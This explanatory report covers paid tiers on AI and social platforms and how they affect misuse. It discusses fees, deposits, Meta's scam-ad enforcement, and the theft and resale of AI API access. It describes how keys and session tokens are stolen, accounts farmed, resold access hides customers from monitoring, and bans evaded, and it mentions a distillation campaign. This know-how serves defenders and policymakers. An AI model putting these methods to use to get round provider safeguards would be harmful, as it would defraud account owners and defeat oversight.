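# Paid Capability Tiers and Misuse on AI and Online Platforms

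## Paid tiers and the kinds of misuse they affect

A paid tier is a level of service that unlocks more features or higher limits for a fee. AI companies, social networks and dating apps sell such tiers, usually in a series where each tier costs more and allows more than the last. Most buyers want the features for their advertised purpose. But a feature that lets a traveller meet people in Lisbon before flying there also works for a scammer who has no plans to travel, and both pay the same price.

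*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), defines misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. The paper addresses harm on a scale that would significantly hurt humanity, but its definition applies equally well to fraud on a dating app if "AI system" is replaced with "platform".

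### What customers buy

The most familiar paid tier is a chatbot subscription. ChatGPT has a free version, and according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, the $20-a-month Plus plan adds more messages, a wider choice of models, faster replies and tools such as file analysis. OpenAI also sells three Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. Its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* says that these plans include the programming agent Codex and differ mainly in how much use they allow and, for the top plan, in speed.

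Software developers buy access in another form, through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to a provider's model and receive answers. Providers charge by the amount of text, counted in tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word. In autumn 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens sent to GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship model, and $50 per million tokens the model wrote. A program identifies itself with a secret string called an API key. The provider bills the key's owner for all use of the key, so anyone who copies it can spend the owner's money.

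Besides money, developers are constrained by rate limits, which cap how many requests or how much text an account may send in a given time. OpenAI's *Rate limits* says these caps are meant to stop abuse such as flooding the service, share capacity fairly, and keep the servers from overloading. Providers sort developer accounts into usage tiers with different rate limits. OpenAI moves an account to a higher tier once its total purchases pass a set sum, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, goes by usage history and account standing, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*.

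On social and dating platforms, subscribers mostly pay for greater visibility to other people. iGeeksBlog's *What Is X/Twitter Premium?* lists the Premium tier of X, formerly Twitter, which includes a blue check mark, at $8 a month on the web in the United States. Android Authority's *Tinder subscription plans compared* (2025) lists Tinder Plus at $24.99 a month in the United States in November 2025, though Tinder reportedly varies its prices by age and location. Tinder Plus removes the limit on how many profiles a user can like and lets the user change location.

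Safeguards are a provider's measures against misuse. Shah and colleagues place some of them inside the model, which the developer trains to refuse harmful requests. Outside the model, automated classifiers or human auditors monitor traffic for attempts to reach a dangerous capability, and access restrictions limit that capability to users and purposes the developer has vetted. Shevlane (2022) makes much the same distinction in *Structured Access*, using the example of a developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medicine from the training text, or leave the model unchanged and refuse access to customers who want it for diagnosis. Refusing access keeps the medical knowledge available to everyone else, but it requires the developer to know something about who is asking.

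A trust signal is an observable fact about a customer that a provider uses to judge how likely misuse is. A confirmed identity or a long record of ordinary use can be a trust signal. Anthropic, for instance, may start a new organisation on limits below its standard ones and raise them as the organisation builds a history. It describes the low starting limits as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. A payment is also a trust signal if the provider treats it as one.

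### Five things an upgrade can add

An upgrade can add reach, credibility, volume, modification or autonomy for someone who means harm. The distinction matters because each calls for a different safeguard, and because what $20 buys can range from trivial to quite useful, depending on the platform.

Paid tiers can extend a user's reach by showing their profile in another place. Tinder's location changer, Passport Mode, comes with all of its main subscriptions and is also available on its own. According to Tinder's *What's Passport™ Mode?*, a user drops a pin on a map and connects with people there, in one city at a time but with no limit on the number of moves. People the user has liked may still see the profile for up to 24 hours after the pin moves. A fraudster can look for victims in a rich city without living there, or work through several cities in a week.

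A badge adds credibility to an account. Twitter's blue check mark used to show readers which of several accounts bearing an actor's name belonged to the actor. Writing for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) point out in *Renting credibility* that X changed the badge's meaning but kept its appearance, so readers still trust a mark that anyone can now buy. After X began reserving the badge for paying users in 2023, many accounts with blue checks impersonated others (Fortune, 2024). The $8 badge helps impersonators by misleading readers about who they are, and gives them no new technical ability.

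Some misuse depends on the volume of requests. TechInformed described a campaign, disrupted by Google, in which someone sent more than 100,000 prompts to Google's AI model, Gemini, to draw out the reasoning behind its answers. The collected responses can help train a rival model to imitate the original. Individual prompts in such a campaign may not look alarming, because the harm comes from the responses taken together.

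OpenAI's prices and limits show roughly how a tier affects a job of that size. If each of 100,000 exchanges uses 1,000 tokens, half sent and half received, the total is 100 million tokens, which would cost about $3,000 on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's lowest paid usage tier allows a million tokens a minute on its flagship models, so under the rate limit alone the job would take 100 minutes, which is hardly an obstacle. But the same tier caps spending at $500 a month, so the job would stop about a sixth of the way through. On the next tier up, the monthly cap is $5,000 and the whole collection would take about 25 minutes. The spending cap can therefore matter much more than the rate limit. It matters much less on a cheaper model, since the same traffic costs $30 on GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the family.

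Some customers can modify a model through fine-tuning, which is further training on their own examples. A law firm might use it to teach a model the firm's drafting style. Shevlane warned that users who can alter a model freely can also retrain it to gain a capability that the developer purposely left out. A provider that hosts the fine-tuning keeps the model on its own servers and can refuse some changes. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning on those terms, at $100 per hour of training for one of its older models, but it is winding the service down and has closed it to new users. Fine-tuning is still sold elsewhere.

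Agent tools give a model autonomy by letting it run code, browse or operate other software through many steps without a person directing each one. They can be cheap. OpenAI charges three cents for a 20-minute session on its smallest hosted computer, where a model can run programs, and a cent for each web search, with the model's own text billed separately. These tools save attackers labour and time. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reported Google's finding that hackers, spies and influence operators were moving from simple prompting to agent-based workflows, which leaves defenders less time to respond.

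Providers often sell several of these additions in one package. ChatGPT Pro combines larger allowances with a programming agent, and X's $40 Premium+ tier combines a boost for the subscriber's replies with extra AI tools. Customers, including misusers, may want only one item in the bundle. A provider that wants to withhold the risky item from customers it knows little about must either separate it from the bundle or refuse them the whole tier.

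### Buying, stealing and renting

Someone who wants a paid tier for misuse can buy it. The provider then deals with that person directly and has some record of the purchase, even if the name on it is false.

Someone can also steal access to a paid account by copying its API key or a session token, which is a stored credential that keeps a user logged in and lets whoever copies it act as that user. The victim gets the bill, which TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* put at up to $100,000 within minutes. More importantly, the thief benefits from the victim's good record. An account that has paid promptly for two years will still look trustworthy to the provider for a while after the theft.

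Renting means paying a reseller, an unauthorised service that sells access to an AI model through accounts or keys it controls. OpenAI forbids Pro subscribers from reselling access or sharing their credentials. It also applies API rate limits to organisations and projects rather than to individual users. This suits a company with fifty programmers, but it means that a reseller's fifty customers can look like one company with heavy usage. Some customers may not know what they are renting. Security Affairs' *Google* describes Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private, custom-built AI for malware and phishing, but which ran on a combination of commercial and open-source AI tools.

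How a misuser gets paid access determines whether the provider sees the trust signals of the misuser, a victim or a reseller. An identity check at purchase can deter a dishonest buyer, but it doesn't stop someone who later steals an honest customer's account.

### The counterfactual question

A misuser who had a paid tier might have managed as well without it. Whether an upgrade makes a difference depends on what it lets a misuser do that the free service, another product or a downloadable model would not allow.

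The answer varies a great deal across the five kinds. Location changing has substitutes outside the platform. For example, the software company Wondershare markets an app that gives a phone a false location, and says the app works with Tinder. If that is true, Passport Mode makes it easier for a fraudster to fake a location, but the fraudster could do so without it.

X's badge, by contrast, has almost no substitute, because only X can put its check mark on an account. In 2024 X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that accounts with more than 2,500 subscribing followers would get Premium features, including the badge, for free. An impostor with a new account has no such following, so the $8 buys them something no rival product can supply, even though the badge is technically the simplest of these upgrades.

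For volume, modification and autonomy, the most important comparison is with open-weight models, which anyone can download. A downloaded model's only rate limit is the speed of the machine it runs on. Its user can retrain it and connect it to other software, and no provider monitors how it is used. Shevlane's case for keeping models on the developer's servers rests on this contrast. A developer can ban a user who breaks the rules, or withdraw a feature that turns out to be harmful, but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

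Some attackers already use downloadable models. SiliconANGLE reported that Google's threat analysts had observed suspected activity by UNC6508, a group with alleged links to China, running open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had broken into, where commercial providers could not monitor its prompts. A provider's refusal to sell such a group a higher tier would change little. But the group needed stolen computers to run the models, which suggests that this alternative has its own drawbacks. Security Affairs also relayed Google's view that most criminals cannot build their own models and rely on established services such as Gemini. This is limited evidence that criminals depend on commercial services, since a person who cannot build a model may still be able to download one, but it does suggest that those services have some advantage in quality or convenience.

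Whether a misuser could have done the same thing without the upgrade seldom has a yes-or-no answer. An upgrade may save them a week of work or the price of a graphics card, or it may give them a better model than any available for download. Each of these helps the misuser, but to a different degree. The answer can also change over time. A hosted model that gave an attacker a clear advantage in spring may give none by winter if a comparable open-weight model has been released in between. Where a close substitute exists, refusing the upgrade loses the sale and may also lead the misuser to move to a system that nobody monitors.

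## What a payment does and does not show about a customer

When a customer buys an upgrade, the provider learns that the customer thought it worth the price, or that someone else was paying. Whether the provider also learns about the customer's intentions depends on a condition that the economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973 for job applicants. Employers cannot see an applicant's ability directly. They can infer it from a degree, even if the applicant learned nothing useful while earning it, as long as less able people find the degree so hard to earn that the better salary isn't worth the effort. If everyone found it equally easy, everyone would get one and employers could infer nothing from it.

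A payment separates honest customers from misusers only if honest customers gain more from the upgrade than it costs them and misusers gain less than it costs them. A flat fee costs both groups the same, so it must be higher than what a misuser gains and lower than what an honest customer gains. No such fee exists when the misuser gains more, and raising the fee then makes matters worse because honest customers drop out first.

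Misusers often gain more from a paid plan than ordinary customers do. A person who pays $20 a month for help with emails may save an hour a week. A fraudster who uses the same plan to write to victims needs one modest success a year to cover the subscription, and may not be paying for it at all if they use a stolen card or a hijacked account. OpenAI sets a developer's usage tier by past spending, which is a reasonable guide to how much capacity the developer needs but a much poorer guide to what they will do with it.

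### Cheap identities and entry fees

A fee might still discourage misuse, because a banned customer loses whatever they paid to open the account. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how large that loss must be and who bears it. They had in mind the forums and auction sites of the early web, where anyone with a bad reputation could sign up again under a new name.

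In their model, strangers meet at random each round and choose to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up the record attached to a name, and in each round a fixed share of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent, because the others refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the last round, so cheating brings no net gain. But if players can change names for free, a cheat can escape a bad record by coming back as a newcomer.

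A convention that newcomers "pay their dues" can still hold the group together. Established players cheat newcomers some of the time and the newcomers put up with it, so nobody with a good reputation wants to start again under a new name. This also hurts genuine newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. If a tenth of the players turn over each round, the group earns about 95% of what permanent names would allow. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does appreciably better in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes. Some mistreatment of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when people can change their names.

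With an entry fee, a newcomer pays once and everyone can then treat them well, which seems kinder than other forms of dues. But money matters more to some people than to others. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which wealthy players feel the loss of each unit of money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average player stays for ten rounds and earns about 10 points by cooperating, so a poor player will pay at most 10 to join. A wealthy player gains one extra point from each act of cheating, so the fee must exceed 100 for its loss to outweigh that gain. Any fee high enough to deter wealthy players from cheating therefore shuts out poor ones. Friedman and Resnick note that the best compromise will often exclude some honest people and still fail to deter the richest cheats. A provider faces the same problem if its customers include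 both students and well-funded fraud rings.

They prefer an identity that its owner cannot replace. A trusted intermediary would issue each person only one identifier for a given community. It would have to know who was asking, but not which identifier that person used. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary sign an identifier without seeing it, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. People could still join under replaceable names, but others would distrust those names, so in the model everyone chooses the irreplaceable kind. Bans would then remain effective without a fee that some people could not afford. A payment card is a poor substitute for such an identifier, because one person can hold several cards and replace any of them.

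### Deposits that misusers forfeit

In a footnote, Friedman and Resnick also mention a bond that a newcomer would lose for bad conduct. They saw an advantage in plain fees because a bond needs a central authority to judge who has behaved badly, and people on the internet often distrusted such authorities. That objection is weaker for AI services and dating apps, which already judge their customers' conduct and ban some of them.

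In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) developed the idea for email and called it an "attention bond". A stranger who wants to reach a recipient must put up a sum of money set by the recipient, who reads the message and then keeps the money or returns it. The sender's expected cost is the bond multiplied by the chance of losing it, which is small for a long-lost friend and large for a spammer, whereas a flat tax on messages would charge both the same. Loder and colleagues stress that screening is possible only if costs differ by type of sender. With an attention bond, the recipient's judgement after reading creates that difference.

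A paid tier could use a deposit in the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an upgrade is worth $30 to an honest customer and $80 to a misuser. The provider can charge a $20 fee or hold a $200 deposit, which it keeps if it concludes that the customer misused the service. If it catches 60% of misusers and wrongly penalises 0.5% of honest customers, the deposit costs a misuser $120 on average and an honest customer $1. Suppose also that some misusers pay with stolen card details, which cost them $10.

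| Invented example | Honest customer | Misuser with own money | Misuser with a stolen card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the upgrade | $30 | $80 | $80 |
| Average net gain with a $20 fee | $10 | $60 | $70 |
| Average net gain with a $200 deposit | $29 | −$40 | $70 |

Everyone buys when there is a fee, and the misusers do best. A $200 deposit keeps away misusers who would have to risk their own money, and it leaves honest customers better off than the fee does. The deposit does nothing to deter a misuser with a stolen card, because the cardholder or the bank loses the $200.

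The deposit also fails to deter a misuser who expects a large gain. Someone who expects to make $500 from the upgrade can put down the deposit and still come out $380 ahead on average. The provider would need a deposit of more than $833 to deter that person, and few honest customers would tie up that much money for a $30 benefit. The result depends heavily on detection too. If the provider caught only 30% of misusers, the expected loss would fall to $60, and even the misuser who expects to gain $80 would buy the upgrade.

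The provider will also keep some honest customers' deposits by mistake, and these can be a large share of all forfeits even when the error rate is low. If 10 customers in 1,000 are misusers, the provider will keep the deposits of about six misusers and five honest customers. Each of those five loses $200, so the provider would need a decent appeals process.

The provider's own interest can also make a payment less informative about a customer. Loder and colleagues found that a self-interested recipient may keep bonds from the senders who have most to gain from being read, as well as from those who waste the recipient's time, so unwelcome senders do not always pay more than welcome ones. A company that keeps forfeited deposits would have the same incentive. It could remove most of that incentive by giving the money away, as Friedman and Resnick suggest for entry fees.

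Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, argued that hijacked computers might make the email scheme infeasible. As with a stolen card, a spammer who controls another person's machine may be able to stake that person's money. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* predicted that people would spend billions of dollars on a system that attracted constant fraud.

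### Payment as friction and as a trail

Even a flat price per message meets Spence's condition for misuse that earns very little each time. At a cent per message, someone who writes ten messages a day pays ten cents a day, while a spammer who sends a million messages pays $10,000. If the spammer earns less than a cent from the average message, the campaign loses money.

Loder and colleagues cite an experiment with email postage in which charging senders made them more selective and reduced the number of messages they sent. Charges that varied with use cut traffic more than a flat charge for access. This suggests that metered pricing, which AI companies use for their APIs, deters bulk misuse better than a subscription does, because a subscriber pays nothing extra for each request until they reach the plan's limit. Metered pricing is a weaker deterrent when each request is worth more to the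 customer. For example, 100,000 exchanges with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $3,000, which might ruin a spammer but would hardly matter to a company trying to copy the model.

Card payments also leave records with the provider, the bank and the card network. A provider can see when several accounts share one card and investigate all of them if one is misused. A banned customer needs a new card as well as a new email address to return, and the police may be able to get a name from the records.

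These records help only if someone looks at them. Around the 2016 US presidential election, Russian advertisers posing as American activists paid for some of their Facebook ads in rubles, according to a Reuters series on Facebook's owner, Meta (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). The currency strongly suggested who the advertisers were, but the ads still ran. In 2018 Facebook began requiring political advertisers to provide an identity document and confirm a US address.

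The best measurements of payment as a weak point for misusers come from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis, Enright and colleagues (2011) followed three months of spam from the message to the sale and made more than 100 purchases from the advertised sites to see which banks handled the money. A handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of the pharmaceuticals, replica goods and software that the spam advertised. A defender who persuaded those banks to stop serving these sellers could disrupt much of the trade. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that the parent company of one bank had already stopped working with the customer involved. It also warned that spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before and that much spam sells nothing directly.

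The spam research concerns misusers who need to receive money. A spammer who sells pills must find a bank that will process card payments month after month despite complaints, and such banks are scarce. A misuser buying an upgrade only needs a card that works once. The research is therefore stronger evidence for putting pressure on the banks that serve fraudulent sellers than for screening customers by charging them.

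Intermediaries can hide who a customer is even when every payment is genuine. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought access to Facebook advertising accounts from three resellers, paying each a signup fee of $30 or less in cryptocurrency. He told them that he meant to break Meta's advertising rules, and they charged him a slightly higher commission. Two of the accounts came through large Chinese agencies that were official partners of Meta, so Meta was dealing with a familiar business partner rather than the person behind the ads. Horwitz's test ads, which offered a return of 10% a week, reached more than 20,000 users.

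### When suspects bring in revenue

A provider that earns money from a suspicious customer has a reason to give that customer the benefit of the doubt. The fullest evidence of this comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November and December 2025. In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion.

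Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems estimated the probability of fraud at 95% or more. A firm that chose this threshold by weighing the two possible mistakes would be treating a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in business. Wrongful bans harm small companies, but that ratio is hard to defend when the users who see the ads bear the losses from fraud.

Meta sells advertising space by auction, and under its system of "penalty bids", advertisers who looked suspicious but fell short of 95% had to bid more to win. This is better than a flat fee because the cost rises with the evidence against the customer. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests after the system's introduction showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. But a surcharge drives out the least profitable scams first and leaves the most profitable ones running,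 and Meta earned more from each suspect ad it still sold.

Meta found in 2024 that more than half of Beijing Tengze Technology's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices. Tengze was then among Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide, and Meta raised the prices it charged the company. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with Tengze, but didn't give a date. Reporters who looked for Tengze's headquarters found that the listed address did not exist.

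Large advertisers also got more chances. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, whereas some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. This comparison overstates the difference in leniency, because an account that runs thousands of ads will collect more strikes than a small one even if the same share of their ads break the rules.

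The documents in which staff gave revenue as the reason for holding back are stronger evidence of bias. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That May, staff found that 800 accounts had brought in $28 million from rule-breaking ads in a single month. Most of the spending came through agencies whose ads, when flagged by automated systems, stayed up until a human had reviewed them. When asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, one employee answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that produced a tenth of the money.

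Stone said that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10% projection rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a better figure. He said that the 0.15% limit came from a revenue projection and was not a hard cap, and that the figures from May were not final. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. These are substantial objections to the estimates of the problem's size, but they do less to answer the charge that revenue influenced enforcement. Stone defended the penalty bids and did not dispute that Meta used them.

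Several plaintiffs have since sued Meta. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the first such suit by a US state, which drew on the Reuters reporting. The complaint alleges that a banned advertiser can return as soon as it gives a new email address or phone number, the weakness that Friedman and Resnick analysed. *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an audit of ads for tools that make fake nude images of real people, also found that many came from repeat offenders whom Meta could easily have identified.

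The legal outcome remains uncertain. In one case, Meta argued that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). In a different case, over ads that impersonated financial professionals, a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*). A ruling for Meta could settle whether it is legally responsible for such ads but leave open whether revenue influenced its enforcement.

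Meta has begun to verify more of its advertisers. In November 2026 one of its policy directors said that it had verified half of them, and Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) gave its target as 90%. A year earlier, Stone had said that verified advertisers supplied 70% of revenue. If the 50% and 70% figures are both right, Meta has verified its big spenders first. But in its own 2022 analysis, seven in ten new advertisers were promoting fraud, banned goods or shoddy products, which suggests that newcomers deserve at least as much attention. Stone said that Meta regularly shuts down such accounts, sometimes on the day they open.

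In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission takes the provisional view that Meta did too little to protect users from scam ads, and asks for effective ways to establish who is behind each ad. Markovic (2026), in *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*, reports that Stone rejected the findings and said Meta had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained.

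If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $9.9 billion based on the company's 2024 revenue. In the internal documents, Meta anticipated penalties of no more than $1 billion, compared with about $7 billion a year in revenue from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. A fine near the maximum would exceed a year of that revenue.

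## How paid AI access is stolen, farmed and resold

A developer account with a long payment history and a high spending limit is valuable to people who cannot open one or would rather not pay for it. Security researchers call the theft of such access LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), by the cloud security company Sysdig, reports that some thieves wanted free use for themselves, while others sold access to people whom providers had banned or to customers in sanctioned countries.

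### From supplier to customer

Suppliers mostly steal accounts or farm them. They often steal them by finding keys that programmers have left in public code or by infecting a computer with malware that copies its stored logins. Farming means registering accounts in bulk to collect the free credit that providers give new customers. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes several other sources, including unused allowances, educational discounts and $200 subscriptions that a reseller divides among several customers. Some accounts also come from people who pay with stolen cards, but Qian relied partly on informal conversations and found it hard to verify what share of accounts these make up.

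A reseller then pools the accounts. Customers send prompts to the reseller's server, which forwards each one through a pooled account and returns the answer. The provider sees the account and the server but not the customer. In China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models, developers call such a service a "transfer station" and can pay for it with everyday payment apps.

When a provider bans an account, the reseller switches to another, and Qian reports that suppliers can have a replacement running within hours. Few people operate the whole chain, so closing one reseller leaves its suppliers and customers free to find another. Techzine described a similar division of labour in a campaign that the security company Pillar observed between December 2025 and January 2026. Its operators found exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Pillar recorded 35,000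 attack sessions on decoy servers, almost a thousand a day.

### Jet Night and the million-dollar bills

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group, reports some of the largest losses. It draws on cases handled that year by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the finding that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. In several cases, the thieves got into the victim's cloud account and switched on an AI service the victim had never used.

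Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that one reseller shifted almost $1 million in costs to a single company while charging customers about $60 a month for unlimited use. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, identifies the $60 service as Jet Night and notes that Google "believes" it runs on stolen keys, which is weaker than proof. David's account of Jet Night also includes an attacker who made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, or about 17 a second.

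If those calls produced the whole bill, each cost about $2. That is far too much for a chat message but reasonable for a programming agent that sends a lot of code with each request. The calls may also account for only part of the bill.

A reseller charging $60 a month would need to sell almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million. The reseller can offer unlimited use because the victim pays for each extra request, so a theft can ruin the victim even when it earns the thief very little.

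Mandiant's clients had trouble serious enough to call for help, so their cases are a poor guide to the typical loss. But Unit 42, the threat research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen losses on the same scale. It handled cases in which a reseller's service was using stolen credentials within minutes, and charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim contained the theft.

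### Poison Claude and farmed credit

In August 2026 Okta, which sells sign-in software, published a study of resellers who said they relied on free credit. One of them, Poison Claude, offered Anthropic's models at 5–15% of the official price per token, and monthly plans with a set number of prompts. Okta saw the prices and advertisements directly. It also found a status page that the operators had left open by mistake, which listed 881 users, 872 of them active. The count came from the operators' own software, and since it listed 99% of users as active, "active" may mean only that nobody had closed the account.

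The sellers told customers that their prices were low because they collected accounts with bonus credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gave new users of its cloud service, and sent each prompt through one of them. Okta judged that fraudulent registrations were probably involved, but that judgment does not establish where the accounts came from. A reseller who used stolen cards would have good reason to give the same explanation, because it makes the discount sound like the result of bargain hunting.

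A second service, Ecomagent, claimed to run on credit for startups. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credit and Anthropic offers up to $100,000, so one successful application could supply a reseller for a long time. A sample answer on Ecomagent's website carried an identifier typical of Google's cloud, but none of the answers had it when Okta tested the service. Ecomagent may have changed supplier, or the sample may never have reflected what customers received.

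Poison Claude charges 5–15% of the official price, so $100 of credit from a farmed account brings in $5 to $15. If the account costs more than that to create, the reseller loses money unless it has another source of income. Qian reports that some Chinese developers believe resellers make their real profit by selling customers' prompts and answers, but could not verify how common this is.

Okta also logged more than 105,000 attempts by bots to register with an AI video company that offered free trials. The attempts came from 251 IP addresses. Kirk (2026) reports in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that they took place within a single month, which would mean about 3,500 a day. Okta's original study gives dates three years apart, which would mean fewer than 100 a day. The number of attempts does not show how many accounts the bots opened.

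Some account sellers also cheat their customers. One offered Okta's researchers a ready-made account with the video company for $40 and said it would last longer than a hacked account. Okta concluded that the offer was a scam by someone with a history of defrauding buyers.

### Session tokens from infected computers

A second study by Okta, from September 2026, examined stolen logins in a batch of data that criminals had posted free on the messaging app Telegram, a common way to advertise paid collections. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta counted the session tokens for each service and checked how many had not expired by 2 August, the day the batch appeared.

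| Service | Tokens found | Not yet expired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft, all services | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Character.ai | 38 | 31 | 34 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related tokens depends on counting Google's tokens, which give access to a person's email and documents as well as Gemini. Anthropic's tokens, which are specific to an AI company, appeared on about 7% of the machines. Okta searched separately for encrypted login tokens and found 2,937, most of them from OpenAI.

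A stolen token may not work even before it expires, because an employer that spots the theft can end the session, and some organisations accept connections only from known network addresses. Okta's figures are therefore an upper limit on how many of these accounts a thief could have entered that day.

The researchers also found 24 API keys that still worked. A stolen session usually gives the thief one person's subscription, with that plan's usage limits. A stolen key can be worth far more because its owner may have set no spending limit.

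### What the buyers receive

Many buyers want a model for ordinary work. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial APIs that academic researchers had used. They first checked the published code for papers from two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called a language model's API, 21 used at least one unofficial service. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same services, repeating the search until they found no new ones. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

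Most of the researchers who wrote those papers worked in places such as China, where they could not buy the models directly. Others faced high prices or had no accepted way to pay, and researchers everywhere are under pressure to publish. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using these services as misconduct in itself, but they worry that a paper may report results for GPT-5 when another model produced the answers.

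Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services, chosen for popularity, access and range of models. Each sold eight models, giving 24 combinations to check. The main test compared each model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, or 46%, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. In three more, they matched the advertised model, but unusually weakly. The method correctly identified known models 96% of the time, so chance errors are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

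The 46% figure does not measure how often buyers received a worse model. In two of the 11 mismatches, the answers resembled a larger model from the same family, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply. Two of the services appeared to replace GPT-5 with a small open-weight model, yet scores on a mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. A model that small should have done much worse. The sellers may have switched only some of the requests, or the test may have misidentified the model.

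Even when a service supplied the right model, it could perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API but about 37% through each of the three services, although the identity test matched the responses to that model every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers reduced how much the model reasoned before answering to save money.

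The problem persists with newer models. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 third-party services that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. Zhang and colleagues had found no link between price and accuracy, but both samples are too small to settle whether paying more helps. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, a fifth of the results had changed, so a service that passes one test may fail a later one.

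Five of the 20 services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At GPT-6 Astra's official price, 60,000 tokens cost 60 cents, enough to cancel out a discount on short prompts. Wu and colleagues confirmed from account balances that one service charged for the extra tokens. They could not tell whether it had added hidden text to the prompts or inflated the count.

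### When someone else is using the account

Resale makes an account's history a less reliable guide to whether a provider should trust the account. If a thief steals a long-standing customer's key and monthly spending doubles, the provider may think a good customer is expanding.

A reseller that pays with real money can look just as reassuring. Its customers' prompts are varied and mostly harmless, its spending grows steadily, and it has good reason to pay on time. Where usage limits rise with spending, as they do at OpenAI, it can earn higher limits just as a successful startup would. Yet the account may be passing along requests from hundreds of people the provider has never checked.

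AI agents make hijacked accounts harder to spot because people expect agents to work at odd hours, a security executive told Axios in *AI accounts become the new attack surface*. But the security company CrowdStrike saw one less careful group send nearly 200,000 requests through a corporate account in two minutes, a rate few ordinary businesses would need.

Bans also work less well against stolen or resold access. If a reseller's customer asks for help with a crime, the provider can close the account, but the customer can continue through another account in the reseller's pool. Banning a hijacked account may cut off the company that owns it. Kirk adds that stolen AI access makes attacks much harder to trace. GBHackers (2025) mentions an operation that used stolen keys for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service to make deepfakes and other harmful content until Microsoft shut the operation down.

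The provider's incentives depend on who pays for the theft. Unit 42 found that victims have very little chance of recovering the money. A provider that makes the victim pay earns revenue from the thief's use. If it cancels the charges instead, it bears the computing costs itself and has a stronger reason to catch the theft early. Okta reports that some AI providers already log affected users out and remove their payment cards to limit the damage.

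### Defences and their costs

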